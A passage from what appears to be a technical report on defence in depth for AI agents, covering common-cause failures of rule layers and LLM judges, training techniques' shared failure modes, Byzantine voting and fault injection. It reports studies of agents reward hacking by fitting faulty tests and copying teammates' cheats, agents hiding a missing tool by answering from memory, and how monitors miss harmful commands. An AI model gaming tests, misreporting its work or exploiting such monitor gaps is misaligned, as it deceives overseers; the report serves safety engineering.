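β = 0.5:    0.05  +  0.05²   =  0.0525   (about 5.3%)
```

The two terms correspond to two minimal cut sets, which are the common cause alone and the pair of separate failures. Even when β is 0.1, the common cause accounts for more than half of the joint misses.

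It also limits what further layers can achieve. Each layer in this table misses 10% by itself.

| β | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If one in ten failures has a common cause (β = 0.1), the ten poor techniques in Dung and Mai's example fail together about 1% of the time. The single good technique fails just as often, so the ten lose their whole advantage over it.

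The last column is probably too pessimistic. Plant records show that common causes do not always disable every redundant part, and the commission's procedures describe the model as reasonably accurate for up to about three or four components and too pessimistic for more. The procedures suggest a β of 0.1 for a first screening to find the groups that need closer analysis. Nuclear analysts can then refine this value using years of operating records, but AI safeguards are too new to have comparable records.

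Software has made β hard to estimate in nuclear plants too. In *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015) call common-cause failure the "principal credible threat" to defence in depth in a plant's instruments and controls. They explain that nobody had a comprehensive measure of diversity, particularly for software, so regulators could not say how much was enough. In one American upgrade, this uncertainty delayed the licence considerably, and the owner eventually had to add more diverse systems, which made the design costlier and more complex.

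According to the IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), a common-cause failure of this kind requires that several components contain the same fault and that an event trigger it in all of them before anyone can repair the first. A designer can try to prevent either condition. But when a rule layer and a judge check the same command one after the other, a command that triggers the fault reaches both by design, so the protection depends on the two not sharing the fault.

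### Measurements on agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) measured how often action gates like those in the database example miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, each labeled allow, warn or block. The 560 block cases show what a gate misses, and the 379 allow cases show how often it raises a false alarm. The rule layer used 174 text patterns and no language model. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

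| Pair | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The multiplication argument holds almost exactly for the rule layer and the judge, but it fails badly for the two judges. Each judge missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed, which gives a β of about 0.46 in the beta-factor formula.

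If the agent in the database example proposed one destructive command a day and the gates missed commands at these rates, a rule layer with a judge would let one through about every 80 days. Two judges would let one through about every 19 days.

To compare pairs whose members have different miss rates, Yang calculates "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each missed as often as the real layers do on average.

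```
Equivalent layers  =  ln(P) / ln(g)

P = share of harmful actions that every layer misses
g = geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates

Rule layer and Opus:   ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188)  =  2.06
Haiku and Opus:        ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054)  =  1.32
```

Two layers score 2 if they fail independently, so that the rate at which both miss an action is the product of their individual miss rates. They score 1 if they miss exactly the same actions, and slightly more than 1 if one layer misses everything the other does and some further actions. A score above 2 means that the layers failed together less often than independent ones would. Unlike the effective votes of a panel, this measure counts the cases that every layer missed.

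A layer could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. Yang reports each result twice, once counting reviews as catches and once counting them as misses.

| Layers | Equivalent layers, escalation counted as a catch | Equivalent layers, escalation counted as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the four judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
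| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |

On the stricter count, 19 harmful actions got past all four judges, while between 7 and 14 got past both the rule layer and a single judge, depending on the judge. One judge with the rule layer therefore let fewer harmful actions through than four judges without it.

Changing the judge's provider made little difference. Yang added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge on two of the three sets of cases. On the stricter count, pairing it with another judge gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers, while pairing it with the rule layer gave 1.83. This agrees with Kohli's finding that judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

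A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang gave the rule layer an extra pack of patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. The pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had let through. A company choosing its next safeguard should therefore test it on the actions that its existing safeguards miss.

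### How far the result reaches

Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get an action past the gates, so a score near 2 is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows both layers.

Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent, although Yang detected no association between them. Before collecting most of the judges' answers, Yang set a limit on how strong an association could be and still count as independence. None of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge met it, mainly because there were too few joint misses to estimate the association precisely. All four met a looser limit, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly related, and Yang rejected that test as a result.

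The cases also favoured the rule layer. Yang had developed the software that contains it, and the team had tuned the rules on one set of cases and added more after a second set exposed gaps. The layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in those two sets. In a third set, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud permissions and software build systems, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Those 46 were most of the layer's 75 misses in the whole test. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of those the other layer misses.

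The evidence for independence was weaker on another team's cases. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts, and every layer missed most of them. The misses of the rule layer and each judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, while those of any two judges were much closer to complete overlap.

Such measurements can go out of date when the model version changes. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call revealed the switch. Versions can differ a lot. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms, while in a later run Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76. Some of that difference may come from how Yang ran the tests, since miss rates also shifted between runs of the same version. The gap between the two kinds of pair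 persisted throughout, so a company could rely more on the finding that a rule layer complements a judge than on any particular miss rate.

### Does an escalation count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other layer did. Counting those answers as catches instead of misses changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in GPT-5.5's favor.

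| Measurement | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, about average |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, like the others |
| Comparisons where a rule layer and judge significantly beat two judges, on one set of cases | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions it catches that the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |
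| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Based on the fourth row, a company with three Claude judges might buy GPT-5.5 because it appears to catch 21 more harmful actions. But it blocks only 13 of them and passes the other 8 to a person. If nobody reads the queue, or if the software runs the actions after a delay, those 8 are not caught.

Yang had no data on human reviewers and so could not say which count is right. A single-failure analysis needs both. If the assumed failure is in the rule layer or another judge, the reviewer is still working, and escalated commands count as stopped to the extent that reviewers refuse them. If the assumed failure is the reviewer, every escalated command goes through and the stricter count applies, so a developer who reports only the first count leaves out the case where the reviewer fails.

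### Hard cases defeat several layers

Yang's rule layer and judges work by different means, which might explain why they overlapped so little. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found much stronger correlation among seven safeguards that also work by different means. These safeguards protect a chatbot from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They include text filters, a separate model that classifies requests, and detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity.

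They begin with the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers fail with probabilities p and q, and r is the correlation between their failures, then:

```
Both fail  =  pq + r × √(p(1 - p) × q(1 - q))

With p = q = 0.1:   both fail  =  0.01 + 0.09r
```

If r is 0, the multiplication argument holds, and two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 1%. If r is 0.43, the median for pairs of judges in Yang's test on the stricter count, they jointly miss about 4.9%, which is still only about half of what one layer would miss. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without removing it, provided the second layer blocks some of what the first admits.

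They then measured which of 100 harmful requests got past each safeguard. The classifier, one of the seven safeguards, blocked nearly all of them, so it had too few failures to correlate much with those of the others. Among the 15 pairs of the other six, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.488 to 0.646.

Those figures are not evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the chatbot already had without them. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same test repeatedly on the chatbot with no safeguards, and the requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the next, with a mean correlation of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had higher correlations, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty.

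Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests, since the chatbot refuses some far more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the mean correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the request explained 71% of the association. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs.

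Correlated failures cause the company the same loss whether they come from a shared flaw or from requests that are hard for both safeguards, but the remedy differs. The company could fix a shared flaw or replace one of the safeguards. If the same requests are hard for both, it needs a safeguard for which different requests are hard, such as a permission check that ignores a request's wording.

The exact share is uncertain. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on how the test measured difficulty and counted escalations. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the share fell by about half on a second chatbot that was better at refusing, and both chatbots were small models from 2023. Each safeguard also received its own wording of every request. The correlations therefore show whether safeguards fail on the same requests, but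 a designer cannot put them directly into the formula, which requires both layers to receive the same text.

### Layers inside the model

Training is the first of the four layers that Bengio and colleagues list, and developers often combine several training techniques. Dung and Mai ask whether those techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe their judgements as exploratory and uncertain.

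They consider seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of the technique, usually a less capable model.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
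- Further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training when it meets new situations.

They then judge which of these could defeat each of seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
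| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a model that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
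| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 |

The top three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses, and all three could fail together in five of the seven conditions. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes, but Dung and Mai expect them to produce less capable models or cost much more, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

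Debate with representation engineering is the most promising combination in the table. The only condition that could defeat both is dangerous generalisation from safety training, which threatens six of the seven techniques. But Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody has shown debate works in practice, or that the two techniques are compatible.

The counts are only a rough guide. A shared failure mode means that two techniques could fail under the same condition, but the counts don't reflect how likely that condition is or how often both techniques would fail if it arose. Some entries are also debatable. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as free of both. Counting them would raise its total from two to four.

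The overlap matters less than it might seem in a single-failure analysis of a deployment, because all these techniques shape the weights of a single model. The analyst has to assume that this model fails. Better training makes that failure less likely, but the model still counts as one component.

### Same input, same controls

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that duplicating safeguards is not enough for defence in depth. It recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted element does not defeat every layer.

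In the database example, the rule layer and the judge differ in only one of these respects, their mechanism, which is the kind of difference Yang measured. Both observe the same thing, the text of the command. If an engineer has changed a maintenance script so that it now deletes the main table, and the agent proposes running that script by name, neither layer can detect the change from the command. Both layers are also under the same authority, because one configuration file controls them.

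Yang's results do not cover failures like these, because every layer in the test was running with its intended settings. Two layers that almost never miss the same thing when they work properly can still both stop when someone edits one file, and β for that event is 1. The company therefore needs a separate β for each common-cause group, and a low value for one group is no evidence about another.

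Unlike both gates, a tested backup under a separate account does not depend on reading the command correctly, uses no language model, and cannot be deleted by anyone who controls the gates.

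## What happens to the rest when one agent or tool fails?

The tests of judges and gates measured components that did not interact. In a team of agents, one failure can cause another, and under the criterion these consequential failures count as part of the first. Without that rule, a design could pass just because the analyst assumed that the other components would keep working normally.

Suppose the company in the database example adds a second agent that inspects each night's backup. The first agent deletes old records only after the second reports that the copy is complete. One night the copy is incomplete, which the analyst treats as the initiating event. The second agent reports that the copy is complete, so the first deletes the originals, as its instructions require. The second agent's failure is enough to lose the data, even though the diagram shows two agents.

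### Following a failure from one component to the next

A failure can travel between agents by at least four routes:

- Messages: an agent acts on a false or incomplete report, as in the backup example.
- Shared memory: one agent saves a false note, and another reads it a week later.
- Imitation: an agent sees a colleague break a rule and does the same.
- Trust: an agent skips a check because it assumes that a colleague has made it.

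To find the consequential failures, the analyst starts a list with the failed component and adds every component that could go wrong because of it. The analyst then repeats this for each added component until the list stops growing.

```
S(0)    =  {c}
S(k+1)  =  S(k) and every component that can go wrong because of
           what S(k) sends, stores, does or leaves undone
Stop when S(k+1) = S(k)
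```

The analysis treats the failure of everything in the final set as a single case. In a team where all the agents read each other's messages, the set may grow to include all of them. It stops growing at a component that behaves safely whatever it receives, such as a database that refuses deletions from the agents' accounts. This set differs from a common-cause group, in which one event can make every member fail directly. Here the failure spreads from one component to the next, so a barrier between two components can protect the second.

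Engineers need experiments to find out whether a message from another agent will make a language model go wrong, whereas with ordinary software they can often work out from the code what a bad input will do.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested imitation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents had instructions not to write code that fitted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

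Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Just one accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6-terra cheated 17% of the time without such an example and 58% of the time with one.

Given those figures, an analyst who assumed that agents cheat independently could greatly underestimate how often both cheat. If two agents each cheated 4% of the time independently, both would cheat in 0.16% of cases. If the second always saw the first one's accepted cheat and copied it 94% of the time, both would cheat in about 3.8% of cases, more than 20 times as often.

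Catching the first cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Every honest program had failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed the others how to pass. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. A monitor that blocks a bad action therefore prevents its direct harm, but other agents may still learn from the attempt if they can read about it.

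Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When the record carried no labels, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning in the team chat, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, placed one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first of two problems, when honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the cheating rate reached only 12%. On the second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

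Even without a planted cheat, 33% of agents in new teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. An analyst would list that sentence as part of the system prompt and record that a fault in it reaches every agent at once.

Cheating also carried over to new work. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, versus 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect, which is useful to an operator deciding what to restart after an incident.

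These results are relevant to safety because agents broke an explicit rule, although cheating on a programming test harms nobody. Fourteen of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and no task could be passed honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With so few cases, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5%. Vaid also cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company would therefore need to test the model it uses on its own kind of work.

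### Hazards that no agent owns

A failure can also persist because every agent leaves it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders at emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the goals. In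 the team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

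To find the reason, Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to record from the transcripts whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, though the labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

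An analyst looking for a broken component might find none, because a coder that stays within its module is following instructions. A coder that rewrites other people's work can also cause harm. But if one module sets a dangerous threshold for treatment, having eight coders does not provide eight chances to catch it, because no one is assigned to check the whole program.

Several natural remedies failed:

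| Remedy | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Review of every module by another coder or the manager | Unreliable, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems |
| A group chat | Partial improvement for two models on the sepsis task, otherwise unreliable |
| A safety specification, which the manager writes before dividing the work | Modest and uneven improvement |
| A safety lead, one coder with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file | Worked for three of five models on the sepsis task, uneven elsewhere |
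| Both the specification and the lead | The most reliable remedy, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender |

The specification and the lead seem to work differently. The specification did not make agents test more or discover more harm, but it probably made their individual decisions more cautious. The lead restored the testing and fixing that a single agent would have done. A similar combination worked best in a third experiment, in which teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects.

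However, the safety lead is also a component that can fail. If it doesn't act, the team goes back to the behaviour that caused the problem. If it is compromised, it can damage every module, because it can change any file. A working lead improves the team's usual behaviour considerably, but a company that relied on it alone would still have a single point of failure.

### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

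Byzantine fault tolerance is a formal guarantee for systems in which faulty members may do anything, including stay silent, send false messages or send different messages to different members. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem in 1982 in terms of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. As long as no more than f of the system's n members are faulty, all the sound members reach the same decision. If the sound members all start with the same value, they decide on that value.

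Surviving f such faults normally takes at least 3f + 1 members. Suppose the members vote on whether to run a database command. No member can insist on hearing from everyone, because the f faulty members may never answer, so each must be able to decide after n - f replies. But the missing replies may belong to sound members whose messages are slow. In that case all f faulty members could be among those that answered, leaving n - 2f sound replies. The sound replies must outnumber the false ones:

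```
n - 2f > f    so    n > 3f    and the smallest group is    n = 3f + 1
```

With four members and one fault, a member must decide from three replies, at least two of which are true. With three members, it would have to decide from two, and one could be true and the other false. This applies when messages can take any length of time. A known time limit does not by itself reduce the number of members needed, but fewer can be enough if they also sign their messages so that nobody can misreport what another said.

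Four agents are enough for f = 1, which means the group can tolerate one faulty member but no more. If all four run on the same model, a flaw in that model can make them all fail at once, even if they never communicate. Suppose each agent fails on one command in 100. If the failures are independent, two or more agents fail on the same command about 6 times in 10,000. If half of each agent's failures come from a flaw in the shared model that affects all four, two or more fail together about 51 times in 10,000.

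Imitation can also cause a group to exceed the limit. A group may start a discussion with one faulty member and end with three because two others copied the first.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only agreement. If all four agents sincerely judge a destructive command harmless, the voting procedure makes sure they all approve it.

### Two studies with opposite results

Two experiments with hostile agents seem to contradict each other. In one, a single hostile agent wrecked a group's ability to agree. In the other, groups of seven agents gave correct answers even when six were "malicious".

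In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number, and all the agents then exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, ending early if two-thirds of them voted to stop. A group succeeded if every honest agent ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, the better of their two models. Just one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

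The hostile agents had too few votes to cause this. Even when there were four of them, the eight honest agents made up two-thirds of the group and could have ended the game themselves, so they must have failed to converge or to recognise that they had. Mentioning possible hostile agents in the prompt also lowered the success rate, even when none were present. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of these runs without the mention and 59.1% with it.

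In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ten school mathematics questions to a group of seven agents, six of which were "malicious". When all the agents could talk to each other, the group answered nine questions correctly. On ten questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, the group answered between one and nine correctly, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

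The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Berdoz and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bad agents | Had instructions to prevent agreement | Weaker models with ordinary prompts |
| Task | Agree on an arbitrary number | Answer a question that has a right answer |
| Success | All honest agents hold one valid number before time runs out | The group's answer is correct |
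| Models | Qwen3-14B for all agents | GPT-4o-mini as the honest agent, GPT-3.5-turbo as the others |

The largest difference is that the bad agents in Zheng and colleagues' test were trying to answer correctly. In the fully connected group, 63% of the mathematics answers were right before the agents exchanged any messages. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right about 57% of the time.

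The result also depends on the task. One agent with a sound argument can persuade six others when they can check its arithmetic, but they have no way to check an arbitrary number. The two results are therefore compatible. The second result is not evidence that language models can exceed the classical limit of one-third, because that limit applies when faulty members may behave in any way.

Zheng and colleagues had also proposed a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when bad agents lie about their confidence. In one test on competition mathematics, one of seven agents gave poor answers while claiming complete confidence. With all seven connected, the majority answer was wrong on every problem. In another test, three hostile agents reduced the accuracy of four strong ones, all GPT-5.6-sol, from 100% to 10%. Accuracy fell only to 93%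 when each agent scored the others' answers itself and discarded the worst. The hostile agents used only this one kind of attack, but the result is a good reason for a monitor to ignore how confident an agent claims to be.

Except for the questions about refusals, these experiments measured agreement or correct answers, and none measured harmful actions. If a gate stays closed until the agents agree, a time-out only stops the work. That is safe unless the work stops partway through a change such as the database move.

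### Faults that researchers introduce on purpose

In fault injection, researchers deliberately damage a message or a tool's reply and observe the effect. A developer could use it to help show that a design meets the criterion. Three recent studies applied fault injection to agents and measured whether the agents completed their tasks. The failure rates below show which faults other components are likely to detect, but they are not rates of unsafe outcomes, because a failed task may be harmless.

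*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. In a typical arrangement, a worker agent gathers evidence, a verifier checks it, and another agent decides. Zhou and colleagues altered, delayed or removed messages between agents. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble.

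| Fault in the message | Share of resulting failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the next agent, which makes the fault visible, but an incomplete message may still look normal. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

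When the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent, 53.0% of runs with faults succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two arrangements without this second route. Those faults damaged only the first route, so the second always carried what the worker had sent. When the fault struck before the routes divided, the gain was less than one percentage point. The second route also barely reduced silent failures, which fell from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Changing the route recovered at least 19.3% of failures, compared with at most 4.5% for changing the model.

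Recovery depended on finding evidence the fault had not affected. In one set of 18 runs, checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued every run when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the fault also affected later deliveries. Forwarding another copy of corrupt evidence repeated the error.

Tools can also fail silently. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran 1,350 tests, each a single run of one task with a particular model, agent framework and fault condition. They injected faults in 450 of the tests, using a mix based on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP tool server projects. About 71% of these faults were explicit error messages. Another 19% were wrong or malformed results that the server returned as if the call had succeeded, and the rest were delays and calls that never returned.

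The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, but 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. Most of the damage was therefore to the quality of finished work, and a system that checks only for crashes would miss it. Agents also received more faulty replies when words in the tool's output were substituted (7.5 per run on average) than when the tool returned persistent error messages (4.2), probably because nothing prompted them to stop working. The study does not score each kind of fault separately, so it is unclear which did the most harm.

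Some agents hid a tool's absence by answering from memory. In one unit-conversion run, an agent never called the converter and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Such answers appeared in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, but also in 21 of the 450 comparable runs without them, so the faults were not the main cause. In a deployment with a backup checker, an agent that did this could report that a backup was good without checking it.

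The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120B, handled faults no better than the 20B version, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agents never distinguished permanent faults from temporary ones. They often attributed the failure to their own parameters and tried again, or switched to another tool.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling customer complaints. With one type of fault injected at a time, agents completed 98.75% of tasks with time-outs, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with limits on how often they could call a tool. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the highest and lowest differ by only four failures. Some agents gave up when they reached a limit, which at least made the fault visible. Changes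 in the format of a tool's data caused more trouble because the errors carried through into later calls.

Gupta's recovery figures count only faults that produced an explicit error. Agents with the simpler of two designs recovered from 38 of 47 such faults. A partial reply could affect the result without being counted. A company that measures fault tolerance from its error logs would miss these faults too.

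A silent fault becomes a safety problem when a safeguard relies on the damaged message. Suppose the agent in the database example proposes a script that clears a test table and then, by mistake, deletes the main one. The tool server receives the whole script, but a size limit cuts off the judge's copy after the first command. The judge approves the shortened copy, and the server runs the whole script. If the judge's copy had been lost entirely, the gate would have stayed closed.

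## Can a human approver be counted as a safeguard?

If the judge in the database example approves a shortened copy of a script, the person who might have refused the full version never sees it. Companies often describe such a person as the last safeguard. In a single-failure analysis an approver is one more component, and a design can rely on them only if they would stop a harmful action after something else has failed. That requires five things:

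- The action reaches the person.
- The person has information about it that does not come from the component they are checking.
- They have enough time to check it.
- A refusal stops the action.
- They refuse harmful actions often enough.

A shortfall in one condition cannot be made up in another, because the shares multiply:

```
Share of harmful actions stopped  =  s × r × b

s = share that reaches the person
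r = share of those that the person refuses (depends on information and time)
b = share of refusals that stop the action
```

In a hypothetical example, 90% of harmful commands reach the approver, the approver refuses 80% of those, and 95% of the refusals hold. The approver then stops about 68% of harmful commands (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95).

### When an AI decides what the person sees

A judge escalates only the commands it classifies as suspicious, so the approver never sees harmful commands that the judge misclassifies as safe. Users also opt out of approving commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

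The prompts that do appear may give the user too little information to judge the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine because it runs a setup script, but approving it allows everything in the script. Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, the study found 105 in which user review contributed to the problem. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31.

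A plain-language summary would be easier to read, but if the agent writes it, the summary will contain the agent's own mistake. An agent that thinks it is clearing out an old test system will describe the command that way.

An approver has less time for each request as the queue grows. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can make 120 in an eight-hour day, and an agent may propose more actions than that in an hour. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit.

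Sending every command to the person solves only part of the problem, as the cut sets for the database example show. R stands for a failure of the rule layer, J for a failure of the judge, and H for a failure of the person. The table leaves out the tool server and the configuration file, either of which can cause the loss on its own. When every command goes to the person, either the judge or the person can refuse it.

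| What the person receives | Minimal cut sets | If the rule layer has an undetected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the commands that the judge escalates | {R, J}, {R, H} | {J}, {H} |
| Every command that passes the rule layer, described only by the judge | {R, J} | {J} |
| Every command that passes the rule layer, with information from a separate source | {R, J, H} | {J, H} |

A judge that mistakes a harmful command for a harmless one will also describe it to the person as harmless. The person's approval is then a consequential failure, and H drops out of the cut sets. The person protects against the judge's errors only when they have information that doesn't come from the judge, such as a count from ordinary database software of the rows the command would delete.

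### How often people catch a dangerous command

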